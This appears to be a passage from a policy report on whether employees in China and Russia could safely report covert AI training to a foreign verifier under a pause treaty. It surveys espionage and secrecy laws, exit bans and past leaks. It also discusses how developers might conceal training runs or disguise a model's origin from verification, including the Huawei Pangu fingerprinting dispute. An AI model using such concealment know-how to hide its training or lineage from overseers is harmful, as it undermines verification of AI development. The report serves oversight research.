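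The export rule's computing threshold of 10²⁶ is 100 times the training limit in the pause that Scher and colleagues drafted. A covert run of 10²⁵ would violate that pause without reaching the rule's threshold, though the model might still fall under the rule because of its size or rank.

Under these rules, reporting that a training run took place is not an export. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under a foreign owner, and the announcement lets the ministry add other cases by notice. The ministry's spokesperson said the basic test is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country, and that ordinary use of Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces doesn't count. Stating the purpose of a training run moves no technology, but sending training code or a copy of the model might, and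 a verifier would find either very persuasive. The registration form requires the recipient's details and the intended use, so an engineer could hardly register a report and keep it secret.

The controls could do more harm indirectly, because once officials have listed a type of model as too sensitive to export freely, prosecutors can cite the list as evidence that information about such a model concerns national security. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, quotes a source who attended or knew of meetings with developers at which officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. This is a single anonymous account, and the October proposal is about exports, but a rule against leaks would remove most of the remaining doubt about an engineer's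 legal position.

### Rewards for reporting the whistleblower

Chinese law also gives an engineer's colleagues a reason to report the engineer. Article 16 of the Counter-Espionage Law requires anyone who discovers espionage to report it promptly to the state security organs, and Article 9 provides for rewards. In 2022 the Ministry of State Security set the amounts in four bands, from under 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000 yuan for the most important information. Beijing's city government had offered up to 500,000 yuan since 2017. Article 47 of the State Secrets Law also requires citizens to report leaks of state secrets. Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing law on guarding state secrets* (2024) mentions commendations and rewards in the law's detailed rules.

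The law protects people who help the state security organs. The second half of its text, as published by China Daily, requires the authorities to keep informants' details secret, protect informants and close relatives who are in danger, compensate them for lost property and resettle them if necessary. Anyone who retaliates against them risks ten days' detention and a fine, or prosecution. These protections don't cover an engineer who reports dangerous training, but they do cover a colleague who reports the engineer for talking to foreigners.

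A person who knows of espionage and refuses to give evidence when officers ask about it can also be punished, with up to ten days' detention or, if the case is serious, up to three years in prison under Article 311 of the Criminal Law. Colleagues who would never volunteer information might therefore give it when questioned.

These laws make it harder to collect good evidence. A verifier would trust matching accounts from two engineers more than a single account, but an engineer looking for a second witness has to reveal the plan to someone who is legally required to report it. The engineer is safest telling no colleagues, but a government can more easily deny a single report.

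Under Article 55, a person who has committed espionage and surrenders voluntarily may receive a lighter punishment or none, and may be rewarded for especially valuable help. So an engineer who panicked after the first message could confess and help officers discover what the verifier knows.

### One report to a foreign verifier

Suppose a developer in a pause has declared a training run as a safety test, which the agreement allows. An engineer on the project knows that the test was a cover for training a stronger model beyond the limit. The developer has hidden this from Beijing as well, and nobody has classified anything. The engineer sends the foreign verifier a message. Each step exposes the engineer to different provisions:

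| What the engineer does | Provision most likely to apply | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the Chinese authorities instead | None, if the report is honest | None in law, but little protection from the employer |
| Writes to the verifier that the run was not a safety test | Criminal Law, Article 111, as "intelligence" | Up to five years if minor, normally five to ten, and life or death in the gravest cases |
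| Attaches logs or chip schedules | Article 111, and Article 219-1 on trade secrets | Up to five years for the trade secrets, or more if serious |
| Attaches code or the model itself | The same articles, and technology export rules if the technology is listed | Fines or prosecution in addition |
| Answers the verifier's questions | Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4, as collusion | Up to 15 days' detention if it is not a crime |
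| Accepts tasks from a foreign intelligence agency | Criminal Law, Article 110 | Three years to life |

Sending the message is enough for an offence, even without the attachments. Leaving them out reduces the number of possible charges, but the verifier then has only one person's claim to weigh against an official declaration. If the state had ordered the run and classified it, prosecutors would not need the argument about "intelligence", and just copying the logs would break the secrecy law.

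A sympathetic court could rule differently if it decided that a private company's cheating is not a matter of national security, or that exposing it served China's interests. Officials might also choose not to prosecute if Beijing wanted to show the world that it enforced the pause. The engineer would be depending on a political decision that nobody could predict when the message was sent.

### What a treaty or Chinese statute would have to change

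A treaty promise not to punish whistleblowers would also have to be written into Chinese law. China generally carries out its treaty obligations through domestic legislation, and an engineer would need a law to rely on in a Chinese court. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make the banned activities crimes under their own law. A pause treaty could copy that clause, so that employees could lawfully report covert training to the police. But the convention does not make it lawful for employees to report their own state to inspectors, so a pause treaty would need an additional clause to protect them.

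China could legalise reports to the verifier fairly simply, because Article 111 makes it an offence to *illegally* supply information to foreigners, and Article 219-1 and the Counter-Espionage Law contain the same word. A statute authorising any employee to tell the verifier about the existence, size and purpose of a training run would make that supply legal without rewriting the three offences. The statute would have to state that contact with the verifier is not collusion. It should also cover honest mistakes, since an engineer who sees only part of a project may mistake a permitted run for a prohibited one.

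The secrecy rules would need to match. Article 4 of the State Secrets Law already provides for disclosing matters that other laws require organisations to make public, and Article 15 lets the secrecy department adjust the scope of state secrets without a vote in the legislature. Officials could use these provisions to exempt basic facts about training runs. The exemption would also have to apply to rulings under Article 53. Otherwise, investigators could ask the secrecy department to rule that an engineer's report had revealed another secret, such as the location of the data centre.

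Chinese negotiators could reasonably object that a foreign verifier might use its contacts with staff to learn about chip design or military customers. The United States would have the same worry about its own laboratories. Limiting what employees may disclose to a narrow list of facts would address part of this concern. China might also insist that employees report within China first, which would defeat the purpose if the state had ordered the breach.

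The statute would have to protect informants from retaliation by private employers, since the existing criminal penalty applies only to officials. Severance pay would reassure almost no one. The statute would also have to stop officials from using other powers against an informant, including Article 33 of the China Daily text, which allows exit bans on citizens who might harm national security abroad.

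Even a well-drafted statute would work much better against breaches by companies than against those ordered by the state, because a government that has ordered the training also controls the prosecutors, the courts and the secrecy department. It could also get around the exemption legally, because Article 15 lets the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decide what counts as a military secret. Unless the exemption also bound the Commission, officials could move a covert training run to a military data centre, and reporting it would again be a crime.

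## Travel controls, family and surveillance

Engineers who report covert training have less to fear from Chinese courts if they leave China first, and leaving would help even if China never changed its laws on reporting. Since early 2025, however, the authorities have made it harder for leading AI staff to leave, with the stated aim of stopping technology and talent from going abroad. There is no public sign that officials had whistleblowers in mind, but the controls also make it harder for staff to take what they know to a foreign verifier.

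### From surrendered passports to travel approval

The first reports came in March 2025 and concerned DeepSeek, whose R1 model had recently made it famous. The Decoder cited insiders who said that employees working on AI models had to surrender their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning AI founders and researchers against visiting the United States. The officials feared that the travellers might leak information or that American authorities might detain executives as leverage.

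Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported on May 26, 2026 that government agencies had begun requiring approval for trips abroad by some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. China had restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies for years, but extending such limits to private firms was unusual. Officials selected individuals by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily have to wait for approval.

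All this comes from unnamed sources. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. In *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, Ghosh (2026) wrote that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that researchers at other firms are also handing in their passports. It credits Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's article doesn't mention this, so the claim needs better evidence.

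Still, needing approval to travel is a serious obstacle, even if officials usually grant it. An engineer has to give a reason for the trip and wait, and a covert training run may last only a few months, so it could end before the engineer leaves. Officials will also know whom to suspect if a report reaches a verifier a week after the engineer lands.

Travel controls may hide another sign of secret work. If 40 well-known researchers suddenly stopped attending foreign conferences, a verifier might suspect that they had joined a secret project. Their absence is much weaker evidence when ordinary travel policy already keeps such people at home.

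### The Manus case

Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore before Meta bought it. While Chinese regulators were reviewing the deal, officials summoned two Manus co-founders based in Singapore to a meeting in Beijing and then told them they could not leave China, the Financial Times reported in March 2026. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). In April, Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and Meta has since begun to separate the two companies' operations and data systems, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

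The Manus case is better evidence of what officials could already do than of the cause of the other travel controls. Bloomberg's sources said the approval requirement was not necessarily linked to Manus, and the restrictions at DeepSeek came a year earlier. Living in Singapore did not protect the founders once they had travelled to Beijing for the meeting. The reported exit ban, an official order that stops a person from leaving the country, came about six months before new rules on such bans took effect. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, thinks those rules now provide a clear legal basis for bans of this kind.

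### The rules of September 2026

The State Council's new regulation on entering and leaving the country took effect on September 15. Article 4, in the text published as Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives three grounds for an exit ban. They add to a broader power in the 2013 exit and entry law:

| Ground for the ban | Who can impose it | Length |
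|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's provincial government once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns |
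| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry or another State Council department | None stated |
| Possible danger to national security and interests (2013 law) | A State Council department | None stated |

The ground concerning acts abroad would apply to an engineer who talked to a verifier while on holiday and then went home. Officials who considered the conversation unlawful could keep the engineer in China for up to three years without a criminal conviction. The technology ground requires a breach of trade rules. Only describing a training run might not breach them, but sending the verifier some of the code could.

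Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval, and that officials may not ban someone under the technology ground just because of their occupation or employer. If that is right, the approvals that Bloomberg described in May must have some other basis, which nobody has published. Song and Guan also distinguish an employer's internal decision to refuse a public official permission to travel from a formal ban that officers enforce at the border. It is unclear whether a private engineer without approval would be stopped at the border, or would get through but might lose the job.

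The authority that imposes a ban must normally tell the person in writing, with reasons and a way to challenge it. Article 6 lets it withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and a suspected leak of AI secrets could involve both. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that many people learn of their bans only when they try to travel. It also cites a count by Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group in Spain, of about 136,000 court verdicts that imposed exit bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. The figure shows that exit bans are routine, but it does not measure the risk for AI staff, because many of the bans probably arose from debts and lawsuits.

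Article 3 creates a smaller risk. Immigration officers checking a person's reasons for travel may ask for documents and electronic data, and may refuse exit to anyone who makes a false statement. An engineer who claims to be going on holiday but plans to meet a verifier has made a false statement, and the evidence may be on the engineer's phone.

The government describes all this as an orderly response to new problems. An official explanation reposted by Zhitongcaijing (2026) mentions citizens whom criminals lured abroad to work in gambling and telephone fraud, and people who illegally transferred technology after leaving. The Cyberspace Administration said the measures were aimed at illegal cross-border activity and would not affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). This is partly convincing, because much of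 the regulation deals with travel warnings, foreigners' visas and the agencies that arrange papers, and the worry about losing talent is real. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the travel restrictions were unsurprising when American companies were offering recruits tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Husbands, wives and children

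On September 28, Bloomberg reported, according to InternetUA, that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad. These executives do work that officials consider critical to national security. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several people to get their relatives' trips approved, and officials plan to add more names over time.

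The rule does not ban travel completely, and Newtalk notes that it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list. It has some precedent, since older limits on scientists and state executives sometimes extended to relatives, according to a later Newtalk article. That article also mentions speculation that the rule is meant to stop whole families from fleeing. Article 4 of the September regulation offers no obvious basis for restricting a spouse who has broken no rule.

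Whatever its purpose, a travel restriction that lets an executive attend a conference in Vancouver but not bring the children gives the executive a strong reason to return. If the executive reports covert training and stays abroad, the family is still where the police can find them.

Chinese authorities have punished relatives of people who speak out abroad. In September 2018 Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur American activist, criticised China's mass detention of Uyghurs at an event in Washington. Six days later her sister Gulshan, a retired doctor in Xinjiang, disappeared. The family learned in December 2020 that Gulshan had received a 20-year prison sentence, and the foreign ministry then confirmed that a court had convicted her of terrorism offences. Her relatives say that she was not involved in politics and that the authorities were retaliating for Rushan's speech.

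The case is extreme. It happened during a campaign in which the authorities detained a very large number of Uyghurs, and the parents of a Han Chinese engineer in Hangzhou would probably face something milder, such as police visits or trouble at work. But an engineer cannot know beforehand how far officials would go over a secret that embarrassed the national leadership. Asylum for the engineer alone would not protect the relatives. Anonymity would protect them for as long as it lasted, but it would make the report harder for the verifier to check.

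### Reporting from inside China

An employee who can't leave China can still send a message, but state controls make that risky even if the employer does nothing. Mobile numbers are tied to their owners' identities, and since December 2019 phone companies have had to scan the faces of people who register new ones. The authorities blocked the encrypted messaging app Signal in 2021, so using it requires a way around the national internet filter. Many AI engineers bypass the filter to get foreign research and software, but doing so leaves traces on the network.

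There is little public information about how Chinese AI developers watch their own staff. The best-documented leak investigation took place at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models. In 2022, employees looking for the source of press leaks obtained the IP addresses of journalists who used TikTok. They wanted to know whether the journalists had been in the same places as ByteDance staff. The company admitted this in December 2022 and said the people responsible no longer worked there. The search failed to find the leakers, which is mildly encouraging for a whistleblower, but it concerned leaks of embarrassing business stories. A developer hiding a state-ordered breach could ask the police for help and would have far fewer suspects, because fewer people would know the secret.

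Employers can also buy monitoring tools. In 2022 Chinese media reported on a system from Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, that tried to predict which employees would resign. It tracked their visits to recruitment websites and the applications they sent. A similar tool could flag visits to a verifier's website. It isn't known which AI developers, if any, use such systems, but a company that makes language models could easily use one to read its employees' messages. The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave these companies a new reason to monitor staff, because officials were worried about data reaching an American company. An audit of what staff had sent to Claude could also reveal other foreign traffic.

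Some employees also have to account for their foreign contacts. Ministry of State Security rules from 2021 apply to organisations that the ministry designates as important for counter-espionage. These organisations must require staff who handle secrets or deal with foreigners to report national security matters to them. They must also brief staff before trips abroad and interview them afterwards. It is not publicly known which AI developers the ministry has designated. Song and Guan advise companies more generally to set controls before their AI researchers travel, including written records and clear limits on what they may discuss. This is a law firm's recommendation and doesn't prove that developers do it. A company that followed it would have records that could help identify suspects after a leak.

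The most certain restrictions apply to classified work. Under the State Secrets Law, staff who handle state secrets need approval to go abroad, and limits on their travel and new employment continue for a period after they leave the post. If the government ordered a breach of the pause and classified the project, it could impose these restrictions on every engineer involved. A company hiding a training run from Beijing can't ask officials to impose them without explaining why. It can hold passports and monitor its network, but an engineer whom officials haven't barred from travel could resign and leave the country.

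### Who has a way out

An engineer who is allowed to leave also needs somewhere to go, and time spent abroad makes that easier by providing friends, a usable language and perhaps a former employer. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

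A team of 50 people chosen at random from that group would include about 12 with some American experience. But a careful violator wouldn't choose at random, and more than 100 of the researchers had no foreign background, enough to match the 85 core contributors to GPT-4. DeepSeek may be unusual, since it is known for hiring young graduates of Chinese universities, but its example shows that a state could staff a serious training run with people who have never lived abroad.

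Some employees would still know people abroad. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were. An engineer in Beijing may well have a former classmate among them. A trusted friend is a good first contact for an engineer who is nervous about reporting, and could vouch for the engineer to a verifier, but investigators would also take an interest in the friendship.

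New ties of this kind may be getting rarer. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, though the figure covers migrants from all countries. Bloomberg suggests that the travel controls may force ambitious Chinese engineers to decide early whether to go abroad or stay. If many of those who want to go abroad do so early, the engineers who remain to work on the most sensitive models will be those least inclined to leave, and probably the least inclined to talk to foreigners.

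*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, who expects elite researchers and founders to keep the means to move while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. The lists of people who need approval to travel may reverse this for someone who wants to report covert training. A famous scientist has money and foreign friends but needs permission to travel. A data centre technician is less likely to be on a list and could fly to Bangkok for a week without a visa. But Thailand is not a safe place to stay, since it deported 40 Uyghurs to China in February 2025. The technician would need to reach another country, probably without foreign contacts or much money. They could tell a verifier where the chips are, but perhaps not what they are being used to train.

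## What insiders in China have disclosed despite the risks

Despite the laws and travel controls, people in China have revealed things that their employers or their government wanted hidden, apparently including how one large developer built its AI models. None of the disclosures below concerned a training pause, but they give some idea of which secrets get out, by what route and how soon.

### The Huawei Pangu affair

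On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter language model that anyone could download. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so the release also promoted Ascend as a Chinese replacement.

Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, an American website where programmers share code. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had started from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model Alibaba had already published. They suspected upcycling, in which a developer copies a finished model's parameters into a larger model and continues training it.

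A language model has several dozen layers, and each layer contains four tables of numbers, called attention matrices, that control how the model relates the words of a text to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers are spread, and plotted the results from the first layer to the last, giving four curves per model. They rescaled the curves to compare only their shapes, then calculated the correlation between the curves of two models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

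The group also tested the method on models whose origins were known. Nvidia had built one of its models from Meta's Llama 3.1, and the two models' curves were almost identical. But correlations between models in the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 is only slightly above the top of the range for one developer's own models. Each curve also has only a few dozen points.

Critics objected that the method also links unrelated models and that the paper cites studies that don't exist, according to dev.ua's *AI conflict in China. Huawei accused of stealing Alibaba's model*. The accuser was also hard to assess. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang, 2025) says the accuser claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. It also says Huawei's code contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team. The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code,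 but the accusation was about the trained parameters.

On July 5, Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied having built the model by further training another company's model, The Star reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. The lab admitted using open-source code from other language models and said it had followed the licences and labelled the code, according to Zhang (2025) in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that an archived copy was still available.

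On July 6, someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team published a long account in Chinese, also on GitHub. The author alleged that Huawei's Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken other companies' trained models and presented them as Huawei's. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's summary, the lab first used Qwen 2.5 and later DeepSeek-V3, which became a Huawei model with 718 billion parameters. The author also described an older case in which the lab added layers to Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 110B and Huawei sold the result under another name.

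Meanwhile, a second team was training models honestly on Ascend chips, with great difficulty, and saw the Small Model Lab get the credit. The author seems to have resented this. The complaint was about colleagues who cheated, but the author was loyal to the project and still hoped that Huawei's chips would one day match Nvidia's.

The author wrote that disguising the Qwen parameters had taken enough computing to train a similar model from scratch, according to a commenter's translation on frontpage, a mirror of an online forum. The author had also heard from colleagues that they had trained the model on bad data to remove traces of its origin, but had not seen this happen. A satellite or a power meter could not have revealed any of this.

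Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote the Pangu post. Most accounts describe a current member of the team, but ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the source a former employee. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reports that Huawei declined to comment on the post and that the author did not answer questions from the South China Morning Post. Alibaba owns that newspaper, which might have made a Huawei employee hesitate. The author had good reason to stay anonymous in any case. Police in Shenzhen had once held a former Huawei employee, Li Hongyuan, for 251 days after the company accused him of extortion, as Global Voices' *Chinese netizens slam Huawei's legal bullying of former employee* (2019) recounts. Li was later cleared. There is no public sign that Huawei found the post's author.

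Later research supports HonestAGI's method but doesn't settle the case. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compared several ways of detecting shared ancestry on a standard set of models, and HonestAGI's was right 99.6% of the time. This answers the critics fairly well, although the set apparently contains few models whose makers had tried to hide their origin. When Zhang and Goldstein tested their own method by adding random noise to two models, the noise ruined the models long before it hid their ancestry. Yet they list Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

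No one has proved that Huawei built Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen, that the author worked at Huawei, or that the older models had the history the author described. Huawei's training logs would probably settle the first question, but no outsider is known to have seen them. The author's account also isn't independent of the technical analysis, because the author had read that analysis before writing.

DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026) reports that Huawei reorganised the Pangu team in 2025, and that Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, took over that autumn and later admitted that the models had not performed well enough. Wang Yunhe, the director of Noah's Ark Lab, left in 2026 to found a start-up. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reports that his departure renewed attention to the affair, but not that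 the affair caused him to leave. Poor performance alone could explain all of these changes.

The Pangu affair is the closest known case to Chinese AI staff reporting covert training, since the main allegation is that a developer falsely described a training run. The insider wrote only two days after outsiders published their evidence, which is encouraging because some employees may keep quiet until they see that someone already suspects the truth. But HonestAGI could do its analysis only because Huawei had published the model's parameters, and a developer that broke a pause would keep its model private.

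### DeepSeek and the banned chips

Reports about DeepSeek concern the chips it trained on. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek wrote in its V3 paper that it had used 2,048 H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In September 2025, in material accompanying a *Nature* article, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned A100s and had used them for early experiments. Its parent company had bought thousands of A100s before the 2022 restrictions.

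The more serious accusations come from two kinds of anonymous source, which are easy to confuse. One kind is American officials. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of banned H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. Nvidia said that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's newest chips at the time, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and the Chinese embassy in Washington complained that the United States was politicising trade.

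It is unclear whether American officials' claims about the chips came from employee disclosures. The officials might have learned about the chips from an engineer, an intercepted message or an arrested smuggler. They also had a policy to defend, so their word alone isn't neutral evidence.

The other accusation came from people closer to the business. In December 2025, The Information reported, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to the report, intermediaries had installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for inspectors to check the equipment, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China in pieces. Nvidia called this kind of smuggling far-fetched, said it had seen no evidence of it and promised to pursue any tip.

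Six sources are much stronger evidence than one, provided they didn't all hear the story from the same person. Some may have worked for brokers or data centre companies rather than DeepSeek. In the same month, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, with China among the destinations. That makes smuggling on this scale believable but doesn't show that DeepSeek was a customer.

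If the story is true, DeepSeek's suppliers broke American law. China had not promised anyone that its companies would do without these chips, and many Chinese engineers probably consider the ban unfair. A source could describe the smuggling without accusing DeepSeek of doing anything wrong by Chinese standards, and perhaps with some pride. Under a pause, a source who reported a violation would be revealing that China, or a Chinese company, had broken China's own commitment. Telling a foreigner is legally risky in both cases, but the second disclosure would embarrass the government far more.

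The timing is more encouraging, because The Information published its report while DeepSeek was apparently still developing the model. A verifier who received such a report during a pause could still do something about the training run, and satellite analysts would know to look in Inner Mongolia, which the official mentioned.

### Files from two state contractors

In February 2024, an unknown person posted more than 500 files from I-Soon on GitHub. I-Soon is a Shanghai company that hacked foreign targets for the Chinese police, intelligence agencies and military. The files included contracts, price lists, lists of victims and chat messages in which staff complained about their pay. They exposed state espionage, but in an accompanying note the leaker accused I-Soon of cheating the Chinese government. The leaker may have meant this sincerely or written it as a precaution.

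Security researchers found internet addresses and software in the files that matched traces of earlier attacks. Within days of the leak, two I-Soon employees told a foreign journalist, from the Associated Press, that the company and the police were investigating it, which more or less confirmed that the files were real. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight I-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security over hacking that allegedly lasted from 2016 to 2023. The police have not announced who posted the files. It could have been an employee, a competitor or a hacker.

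Geedge Networks sells systems for censoring and monitoring the internet. Its chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known for designing China's national internet filter. In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of internal material from Geedge and a state laboratory that works with it appeared online. The files showed that the company had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and had worked for Chinese regions including Xinjiang. Amnesty International, the research group InterSecLab and several news organisations had already spent about a year studying leaked Geedge documents when they published their findings that month. Amnesty also used trade records to trace the equipment in Pakistan. As with I-Soon, nobody has publicly established whether an insider or an outside hacker took the files.

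Counting either leak as whistleblowing would therefore be a guess. But both show that China's secret programmes depend on companies that guard their secrets less well than a ministry would. A covert training run would also need such companies, for example to supply chips or cooling equipment. Their contracts and chat logs could be more useful to a verifier than an engineer's word, because outsiders can compare them with other records. However, a year of checking would be too slow to stop a covert training run.

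### Li Wenliang's reprimand and vindication

Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, is the only source in these cases whose name is public, and he had not planned to speak publicly. On December 30, 2019, he told former classmates in a private chat group that seven patients from a Wuhan seafood market had SARS. He asked them to warn their families but not to pass the message on. Screenshots showing his name spread across the Chinese internet within hours.

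On January 3, the police made Li sign a reprimand for spreading false statements that had seriously disturbed public order. He had in fact mistaken Covid-19 for SARS, which is caused by a related virus. On January 20, the government's experts publicly confirmed that Covid-19 was passing between people. Li, who had caught it at work, told his story to journalists from his hospital bed and died on February 7.

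Li's death caused an outburst of anger online, and the central government sent investigators to Wuhan. On March 19, they concluded that the reprimand had been improper. That same day, 76 days after Li had signed the reprimand, the Wuhan police withdrew it, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers. In April the authorities declared him a martyr, one of the highest honours in China.

Chinese officials can evidently decide that a person they punished was right, but several things made this easier in Li's case. By March, nobody could deny the disease existed. Blaming the Wuhan police also protected the national leadership, and Li was a Party member who had told only other Chinese doctors. By contrast, Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who filmed conditions in Wuhan and posted the videos on YouTube and Twitter, was sentenced to four years in prison in December 2020.

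An engineer who reported a company breach within China might hope for the treatment Li eventually got, if the leadership could blame the company or city officials. If the state had ordered the breach, the leadership would have to blame itself. It might also be able to deny a training run in a closed data centre indefinitely, unlike an epidemic.

### Which secrets got out, and how quickly

The cases differ mainly in whose interests the disclosure threatened:

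| Case | What the disclosure concerned | Was the source public? | How long exposure took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Pangu | Alleged deception by a company | No | Under 10 months for Pangu Pro MoE, up to about 14 for the older model |
| DeepSeek's chips | A foreign export ban | No | Apparently before development of the model had ended |
| I-Soon | Espionage for the state | No | About eight years from the first alleged hacking |
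| Geedge | Censorship, at home and for foreign governments | No | About seven years from the company's founding |
| Li Wenliang | A danger that local officials played down | Yes | Hours for the message, three weeks for official confirmation |

The Pangu periods are upper limits, because Huawei could not have copied Alibaba's models before their release in September 2024 and April 2024. Allowing for that, the allegations about companies came out within months, while two programmes that served the state went on for years. This fits what one would expect from the law. An engineer who accuses managers of fraud can claim to be defending China's interests, as the person who wrote the Pangu post more or less did, but someone who exposes state hacking cannot.

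Staying anonymous seems to have worked, as far as the public knows. The Pangu author and the person who leaked the I-Soon files both used GitHub, which probably helped because the Chinese authorities can't easily block a website that the country's programmers need for their work. When they blocked it in January 2013, programmers protested and it was soon available again.

None of these people was an AI employee telling a foreign government that China had broken an agreement. The Pangu author worked in AI but described a commercial deception, and the I-Soon files exposed a state secret unrelated to AI. Information clearly does get out of China, but these cases provide little evidence of how much would get out about a state-ordered breach.

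These cases also can't be used to calculate a rate of disclosure, for the same reason as the famous cases that Beri and Baker collected. The public record would look much as it does now whether one Chinese company had misdescribed a training run or 100 had, provided that only one employee had spoken. The record could also make employees seem more silent than they are, because it leaves out anyone who reported quietly to a Chinese regulator or a foreign intelligence agency.

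## Reporting risks in Russia and the Gulf states

Authoritarian states discourage reports of covert training in different ways. Russia can imprison a citizen for confidential contact with foreigners even if the citizen reveals no secrets. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia depend on foreign engineers, who can lose the right to live there if they lose their jobs but can also report what they know after returning home.

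### Russia's treason offences

In July 2022, a few months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia rewrote its treason offence and created a new offence. Under Article 275 of the Criminal Code, as amended by *Федеральный закон от 14.07.2022 № 260-ФЗ* (2022), a Russian citizen commits treason by spying, joining the enemy's forces, or giving state secrets to a foreign state or an international or foreign organisation. Treason also includes giving any of these bodies financial, technical, consultative or other help with activity against Russia's security. The sentence is 12 to 20 years in prison. Since April 2023 it can also be life, according to the EUAA, the EU's asylum agency.

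The new offence, Article 275.1, carries three to eight years in prison. It applies to a Russian citizen who sets up and maintains confidential cooperation with a representative of a foreign state or an international or foreign organisation. The citizen must intend to help with activity they know is directed against Russia's security, but can commit the offence without passing on any information.

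Suppose Russia has joined a pause, and a verifier sends an engineer in Moscow an encrypted message asking what a cluster of chips was running in October. The verifier is a foreign state or an international organisation, and the exchange is confidential. If the engineer answers that question and then another, they are arguably maintaining confidential cooperation with the verifier. Their best defence to a charge of confidential cooperation is that checking a treaty Russia signed can't be activity against Russia's security. The law gives little help, because it doesn't define that phrase for this offence. For a neighbouring offence, it defines the phrase as committing any of a list of crimes that includes treason and confidential cooperation itself.

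The defence would probably fail in practice. According to Mediazona's *Russia’s “treason‑lite” law* (2025), a typical prosecution rests on a classified memo from the FSB, the security service, linking the foreign contact to an intelligence agency, and on a secret expert opinion on any information shared. Defence lawyers can't commission their own opinion. If the verifier passed its findings to any foreign intelligence service, which is quite likely, the memo might be accurate.

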